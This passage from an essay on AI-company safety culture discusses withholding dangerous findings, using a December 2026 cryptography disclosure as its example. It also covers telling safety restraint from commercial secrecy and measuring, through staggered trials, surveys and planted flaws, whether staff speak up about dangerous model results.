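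Courses can teach a simple screening method such as the *Dual-Use Quickscan*, an online questionnaire that helps life scientists decide whether a project needs closer attention. Screening every project briefly is less of a burden than reviewing each one thoroughly, but it works only if someone can judge the difficult cases. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that official reviews had identified very few worrying studies despite a huge increase in US biodefence funding, and that the proposed procedures did not specify how to weigh benefits against harms. Dangerous results may be rare, or reviewers may be missing them.

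An AI company could build a course around a real result it once considered withholding. Participants would choose one of the five options, write down why, and then hear what the company did and what happened afterwards. The instructor should also include a case where the company was too cautious, since researchers who hear only about narrow escapes may learn to withhold everything.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

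A joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December 2026 describes an unusually clear case of restraint (Anthropic, 2026). The companies disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

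They gave reasons and told people what to do. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, so organisations can protect themselves by switching to them. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

Anthropic had made a different choice in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. Together, the two decisions give staff a principle for their own work, which is to publish an attack when nobody depends on what it breaks and withhold it while people still need time to protect themselves.

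The contrast is also some evidence that safety was the reason for withholding the stronger result. The subject and the company were the same, and publishing that result would have brought the company's researchers more fame. But the announcement advertised how capable the companies' models are without revealing their trade secrets. Because the government was involved, staff also can't be sure how much the companies decided for themselves.

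Withholding details did not prevent alarm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the statement came out. Partial information can also help rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. Anyone who reads the December statement learns that weaknesses exist and that AI can find them.

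The companies evidently thought the warning was worth this risk, because defenders need a reason to hurry. They also pointed out that other laboratories are advancing. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others may soon do the same. On the earlier calculation, that makes a long silence less useful and a quick repair more urgent.

Outsiders can't check the findings, but they have slightly more evidence than the companies' word. According to Anthropic, the US government referred to the discoveries in its own announcement on 2 December and has called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. This suggests that officials took the findings seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone outside the companies checked the mathematics. A company that withholds a result can offer better evidence by asking a few qualified people with no stake in it to examine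 the work and say publicly whether it is correct.

Managers at both companies could teach from the case while people are still talking about it. They could explain who made the decision, who argued against it and how the researchers will get credit. They could also say what would allow publication, such as most major systems switching to the new standards. The public statement gives no such condition, and if staff never hear of one, they may conclude that results sent for safety review never get published.

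### Telling restraint from commercial secrecy

A company may withhold something for safety, for profit, or for both, and colleagues can't tell which from any single sign. But the two motives lead to different choices in some situations, and colleagues can watch for those.

| What to look at | More consistent with safety | More consistent with profit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety results | The company publishes them, including embarrassing ones | It publishes only those that flatter its products |
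| Reasons | It describes the kind of harm and who could cause it | It mentions safety without further explanation |
| Scope | It removes the dangerous part and publishes the rest | It withholds everything, including harmless parts |
| Access | Competitors and outside experts who need the result can get it | Only the company's own product teams can use it |
| Duration | It names a date or condition for release | The secrecy has no end, or ends when a product launches |
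| Cost | It also gives up using or selling the dangerous capability | It sells the capability while keeping the method secret |

The access a company grants and the advantages it gives up are probably the most informative signs, because they are hard to fake. A company that gives a competitor the details of a flaw loses an advantage, whereas writing a paragraph about possible harm takes almost no effort. Even so, a company may have a good safety reason to refuse access, such as the competitor's poor security.

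Publication counts can also mislead readers about why a company withholds papers. Suppose a company reviews 60 safety papers in a year, half of them flattering to its models and half embarrassing, and approves 27 of the flattering papers and 12 of the embarrassing ones. The company may be protecting its reputation, but safety could explain some of the difference, because a paper on how to break the company's own model is both embarrassing and dangerous. A fairer comparison would use papers that independent reviewers had rated as equally dangerous without knowing which company's model they concerned.

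Staff know more than outsiders about which papers were held back. A team lead who wants them to believe in restraint should be willing to say "we held this one back for business reasons" when that is true. That explanation is less flattering, but it gives her team more reason to believe her when she says a result is too dangerous to publish.

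## Testing whether a programme has worked

Suppose that for a year an AI company has run monthly case discussions and asked mentors to read raw test results with their juniors. It wants to know whether its researchers are now more likely to speak up about a dangerous result. The number of reports they file is the easiest evidence to find, but it can rise or fall for several reasons.

### What a rise in reports can mean

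The number of reports depends on how many problems there are, how many of them people notice, and how many of those they report:

reports = problems × share noticed × share of those reported

If a company has 20 problems in a year, and staff notice 50% of them and report 40% of the ones they notice, it receives 20 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4 reports. If it has 15 problems the next year, and staff notice 60% and report 70% of those, it receives 15 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 6. Reports have gone up even though the company has fewer problems. But it would also receive 6 reports if staff noticed and reported problems at the same rates as in the first year and the number of problems rose to 30.

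The US military faces the same difficulty with sexual assault. It counts reports every year but runs a confidential survey only every second year to estimate how many people experienced an assault. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) states that officials could not fully interpret a 4% fall in reports because there was no survey that year.

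The *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), gives the results of the next survey. The estimated number of active-duty members who experienced unwanted sexual contact in the previous year fell from 29,061 in 2023 to 20,492 in 2025. The number of reports fell much less, so the estimated share of victims who reported rose from 25% to 33%.

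Another measure from the same survey does not show this rise. When asked directly, 34% of female victims and 16% of male victims, or about 25% of all victims, said they had reported. The Department of War's *FY25 Annex 1* describes the rates for women and men as unchanged since 2023. One possible explanation is that the 33% figure divides all the reports made in a year, apparently including some about older incidents, by the number of people assaulted that year. If assaults become rarer while people go on reporting old ones, the ratio rises even if nobody has become more willing to report. An AI company can avoid this by counting only reports about problems that arose in the period it is studying.

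Reports can also rise simply because people get used to a system. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed almost 5.9 million reports from English hospitals. The national system received about 67,000 reports from 2003 to 2005 and more than a million in a single year by 2013. Hospitals surely did not become that much more dangerous. Reporting rates had no significant link to hospitals' death rates or patient satisfaction. They were slightly higher where staff thought their hospital encouraged reporting and slightly lower where staff thought it punished people. Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is.

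The EU's code of practice for the most powerful AI models, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists active use of reporting channels as one sign of a healthy risk culture. This is reasonable as long as regulators also check the other signs it lists, such as whether companies act on reports and whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. A complete lack of reports at a company of 2,000 people is a cause for concern, but a company that receives 40 reports is not necessarily safer than one that receives 20.

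### Setting up the test

A company should first choose one behaviour to measure and define it precisely enough that two strangers would agree on whether it had happened. "Cares about safety" is too vague. Suppose the company has 96 researchers in 12 teams of eight. It gives each researcher a batch of model answers to review, including one dangerous answer that the automatic grader marked safe. The behaviour to measure is telling someone about that answer within two working days.

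Before it collects any data, the company should write down this definition, the measurement dates and the smallest improvement it would consider worthwhile. Otherwise, someone who measures ten things can later pick the one that improved most.

**Recording a baseline.** The company then measures the behaviour before the programme starts, preferably twice. If 30% of researchers flag the answer in September and 40% in December, the behaviour was already changing before the programme began. Companies also often launch programmes just after an incident, when people are unusually alert, so behaviour may slip back towards normal whatever the programme does.

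**Staggering the start.** The company randomly picks six teams to start in January and has the other six wait until July. In June it measures everyone again. Suppose 40% of researchers in both groups flagged the dangerous answer at baseline. By June the figure is 65% in the teams that have started and 50% in those still waiting, perhaps because a scandal at a competitor has made everyone more careful. With only a before-and-after comparison, the company would attribute the full rise of 25 percentage points to the programme, but 10 of those points would probably have come anyway, since the waiting teams improved by that much without it.

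With more than two starting dates, this becomes a stepped wedge trial. Every group eventually receives the programme, in random order (Brown and Lilford, 2006, *The stepped wedge trial design*), which makes it easier to persuade people to take part. In *Effect of an Intersectoral Telemedicine Intervention on Hospitalization in Nursing Home Patients*, researchers chose the design partly to encourage nursing homes to commit to the project, and started the programme in a new set of homes every three months.

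A company with only one trainer has to stagger the start anyway, and choosing the order at random takes almost no extra effort. Making teams wait solely for measurement is harder to defend. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that this is unethical if the organisers already know that the programme works. Few AI companies could claim to know that a programme on speaking up works.

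With a staggered start, later months always include more teams that have started, so if everyone is becoming more careful over time, the programme will look better than it is. *Design, rationale and analysis plan for the Stand Up for Health trial* therefore includes an adjustment for time in the planned analysis of 11 contact centres, which had five different starting points. Teams still waiting may also hear about the sessions from those that have started. The company can reduce this by giving teams that work closely together the same starting date.

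People are likely to behave well the week after a session, so the company should wait at least four months before measuring, as the trials of lab discussions did, and measure again after a year. By then every team will have started the programme, so the later result can show whether an improvement has lasted but is weaker evidence of what caused it. The company should also use new material each time, because people may answer a questionnaire differently just because they have seen it before. Plemmons and colleagues used comparison labs partly for this reason.

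People will answer survey questions honestly only if they believe nobody can identify them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, showed research leaders survey results only for groups of at least ten respondents. Under that rule, a company could not publish separate results for a team of eight.

Even averages for groups of ten or more can reveal one person's score if the groups overlap. Suppose a company publishes an average score of 3.0 for a department of 11 people and 3.2 for the ten who are not managers. The 11 scores add up to 33 and the ten to 32, so the manager must have given a score of 1. An outside firm should check for such overlaps before it passes on any results.

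For very sensitive questions, a company can add chance to the answers, as the Dutch survey did for fabrication and falsification. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Because a "yes" may come from the coin, it doesn't show that the person did what the question asks about. If 60% answer "yes" when asked whether they kept quiet about a safety concern, about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 10% come from the half who told the truth, so about 20% of staff kept quiet. This method makes the estimate much less precise, raising the margin of error with 96 people from about 8 points to about 20.

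### How large a change a company could detect

People in the same team tend to behave alike, because they share a manager, a workload and each other's example. Ninety-six researchers in 12 teams therefore provide less information than 96 people who have never met. The intra-cluster correlation measures how alike teammates are, from 0 if they are no more similar than strangers to 1 if they all behave identically. For teams of m people with a correlation of ρ, the information shrinks by a factor called the design effect:

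design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If the correlation is 0.1, teams of eight have a design effect of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. The 96 researchers count as only 96 / 1.7, or about 56 independent people, with 28 in each half of the test.

Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, set out how to calculate the smallest difference that such a test can reliably detect. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Those choices produce the 2.8 in the formula below, and 0.25 is the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have:

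smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.25 / 28) ≈ 0.37

If 40% of researchers speak up at baseline, the programme would have to raise that share to about 77%, an increase of 37 points. Using a more exact variance would lower the required increase slightly, and allowing for the small number of teams would raise it again.

Few of the programmes described so far could plausibly achieve such a change. A rise from 40% to 55% would be worthwhile, but this test would detect it only about one time in five. The measured difference would have to reach about 26 points to be statistically significant, so a company that detected the 15-point improvement would greatly overestimate it. A company that found nothing might wrongly cancel a useful programme.

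The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients' satisfaction with care*, a workplace trial, used 0.037 in its planning, an estimate from Italian public servants. With that value, the smallest change the company could detect would be about 32 points. But a norm makes teammates behave alike, so the correlation could easily be higher in a study of norms. At 0.3, the smallest detectable change would be about 50 points.

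Adding people to the same teams makes an effect easier to detect, but only up to a point. Hemming and colleagues describe a trial with 40 teams of midwives that aimed to raise breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50%. If the correlation between outcomes within a team was 0.005, 22 women per team would be enough to detect that rise. If it was 0.07, no number of women per team would be enough, and the smallest rise the trial could detect was 12 percentage points.

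A company with 12 teams therefore needs more teams, which it can get only by pooling its data with other companies. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.1, the same formula gives these totals:

| Improvement to detect | Teams needed | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 42 | 336 |
| 15 percentage points | 74 | 592 |
| 10 percentage points | 168 | 1,344 |

Six companies with 12 teams each would together have almost enough teams to detect an improvement of 15 points. They would have to agree on the behaviour, the test material and the dates. Each would draw lots among its own teams, so that a generally careful company would not distort the comparison. An outside body could hold the data and publish only combined results, much as AIWI and Coventry University plan to do with their survey of AI staff.

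These figures are for a single comparison between two groups. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains that a design with several starting dates can detect somewhat smaller changes because it also compares each team with itself. Detecting a change would still be difficult with 12 teams.

In tests with fewer than about 30 groups, common statistical methods also too often find effects that aren't there, according to *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*. Many researchers face this problem, since *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* reports that the typical trial of this kind may have as few as 12 groups.

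A simple remedy is to analyse the 12 team averages instead of the 96 individual results. There are 924 ways to divide 12 teams into two groups of six. The company can calculate the difference between the two groups for each division and count how many differences are at least as large as the one it found. If fewer than 5% are, chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Choosing what to measure

Besides planting a flaw, as in the test described above, a company can survey its staff, stage scenarios or audit its records. Of the five levels of outcome, surveys mostly measure attitudes and self-reported behaviour. The other methods come closer to measuring what people actually do.

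| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous climate survey | What people think happens in their team | They may be wrong or give flattering answers |
| Staged scenario | What people do in a realistic exercise | They usually know it is an exercise |
| Planted flaw | Whether they notice and report something in normal work | It involves deception and can damage trust |
| Audit of notes and decisions | What the team recorded | It misses whatever nobody wrote down |

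**Climate surveys.** An organisation's research climate is what its members see colleagues and leaders expect, support and reward. The Survey of Organizational Research Climate (SOURCE) was the first validated questionnaire designed to measure how far that climate supports research integrity. Its 32 questions, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, include some on how fairly supervisors treat juniors and whether people understand the procedures for reporting misconduct. As *Perceptions of Research Integrity Climate in Hungarian Universities* explains, respondents can also answer that they have no basis for judging, so newcomers don't have to guess.

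Martinson, Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Initial Results from the Survey of Organizational Research Climates*, tried the questionnaire on research staff at 42 veterans' health facilities. About half responded, giving more than 5,200 usable answers. The results resembled those from universities, which suggests that the survey also works outside them. Scores varied more within facilities than between them. An AI company should therefore compare its departments, because a good overall average can hide one where people are afraid to speak.

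*Explaining variance in perceived research misbehavior*, a survey in Amsterdam, found that the questions within each SOURCE scale produced consistent answers, with reliability scores from 0.81 to 0.87 out of 1. But consistent answers can still be wrong. For example, a team could agree that everyone speaks freely because nobody has yet had bad news to deliver.

Some evidence links SOURCE scores to conduct. Martinson and colleagues describe an earlier study of about 1,000 academics and postdocs at 40 leading US medical centres. More than 46% admitted to at least one of four neglectful practices in the previous three years, and five of the seven SOURCE scales were linked to those admissions. A bad climate may encourage neglect, but people who engage in these practices may also prefer to blame their department.

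A newer questionnaire deals more directly with how colleagues treat each other. *Climate of Accountability, Respect, and Ethics Survey (CARES)* (Martinson, Smallfield and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 questions on civility, conflict resolution, accountability between colleagues and responses to harassment, using samples of 1,384 and 868 academic researchers. Neither questionnaire is about dangerous AI systems, so a company would have to add its own questions, such as whether people think a colleague could delay a release without harming their career, and check that staff interpret them as intended.

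Someone also has to act on a survey's results. Martinson, Mohr and colleagues, in *Main outcomes of an RCT to pilot test reporting and feedback*, randomly divided veterans' health facilities into two groups. Research leaders in both groups received a written report of their SOURCE results, and those in one group also discussed it by phone. Eight of the 12 leaders interviewed in the phone group had planned or taken some action, compared with three of the nine who got only the report. With so few leaders, this difference could easily be due to chance, but a phone call is easy enough to be worth trying.

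A company can ask a team to hold a mock release meeting in which an actor plays an impatient project lead and one document contains a worrying result. Observers record who mentions it and how the others respond. This shows whether people can object, though they may be braver when they know the release isn't real.

Covert scenarios are more realistic but harder to justify. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" phone 22 hospital nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug, which was harmless. An observer stopped 21 of the nurses on their way to give it. In a 1977 study where the drug was familiar and nurses could consult colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. A single scenario can therefore mislead researchers about how willing people are to object. Covert scenarios can also humiliate those who fail, and an AI company could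 learn much of the same from an exercise that staff know about.

Airports use a gentler form of covert testing. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then notifies screeners that the threat was fake as soon as they have made their decision. An AI company can similarly plant dangerous answers in batches of test results.

Planted flaws can also help estimate the number of real problems. Suppose a company plants 40 flaws. According to the review logs, staff noticed 24 of them (60%) and reported 12 of those (50%). If the company received six reports of real problems in the same period, it probably had about 6 / (0.6 × 0.5) = 20 such problems. This assumes that real problems are as easy to notice and report as planted ones. The estimate is also rough, because with only 40 planted flaws, anything from about 13 to 33 real problems would be plausible.

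As with planted flaws in red-teaming, the company should warn staff in advance and use only test copies. It should list every flaw and remove them all before release. It should tell people about each test soon afterwards and never use the results to discipline anyone. It should not fake an emergency so alarming that someone might call a regulator, or pretend to punish a colleague to see who objects.

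Planting flaws also creates a safety risk, because people who expect them may dismiss a real one as another test. The company can require staff to treat every flaw as real, and appoint someone outside the project who can confirm within an hour whether a flaw was planted.

An auditor can take a random sample of notes from release meetings and record whether anyone raised a concern, whether someone answered it and whether the decision changed. The auditor should not know which teams have started the programme. Two people should read the same notes separately, because they may disagree about what counts as a concern.

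In the trial with the veterans' health facilities, two people read each interview to decide whether the leader had acted, and they agreed 81% of the time. They would have agreed about half the time by chance. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was (0.81 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.62, which the researchers considered moderate agreement.

An audit can miss real changes, such as the shared spreadsheets that one of the Illinois labs set up instead of writing a data plan. A survey can also suggest a change that didn't happen. After the discussions in those labs, more people said their lab had a data management plan, but Plemmons and colleagues think the discussions may just have made people aware of existing plans. A company that uses both methods is more likely to catch such mistakes.

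### What can distort the results

The people who most need a programme may be the least likely to join its evaluation. Before the trial with veterans' health facilities, the researchers ranked facilities by how receptive they expected the leaders to be to suggestions for improvement. In the least receptive third, 64% of leaders took no part in the trial or its follow-up, compared with 36% in the middle third and 46% in the most receptive. An AI company can reduce this problem by measuring every team assigned to the programme, including those that skipped the sessions. If it counts only the teams that attended, it may mistake the habits of keen managers for an effect of the programme.

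**Social desirability bias** is people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. Hofling's team also described the phone call to 12 other nurses and asked what they would do. Ten said they would not give the drug, although almost every nurse who received the real call was about to give it. A programme can make this bias worse by teaching people which answer the company wants. If the share of researchers who say they would report a danger rises from 60% to 90%, but they flag no more planted flaws than before, they have probably learned the right answer without changing their behaviour.

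A measure can become unreliable once people's pay or reputation depends on it, because they may game it. Suppose an executive gives a bonus to managers whose teams file at least ten safety reports a quarter. A team with three real problems can split each into two reports and add four about spelling mistakes. The team meets the target, but investigators have more to read and may take longer to reach the serious cases. The executive could instead reward managers for fixing reported problems and ask an auditor to check a random sample of the fixes.
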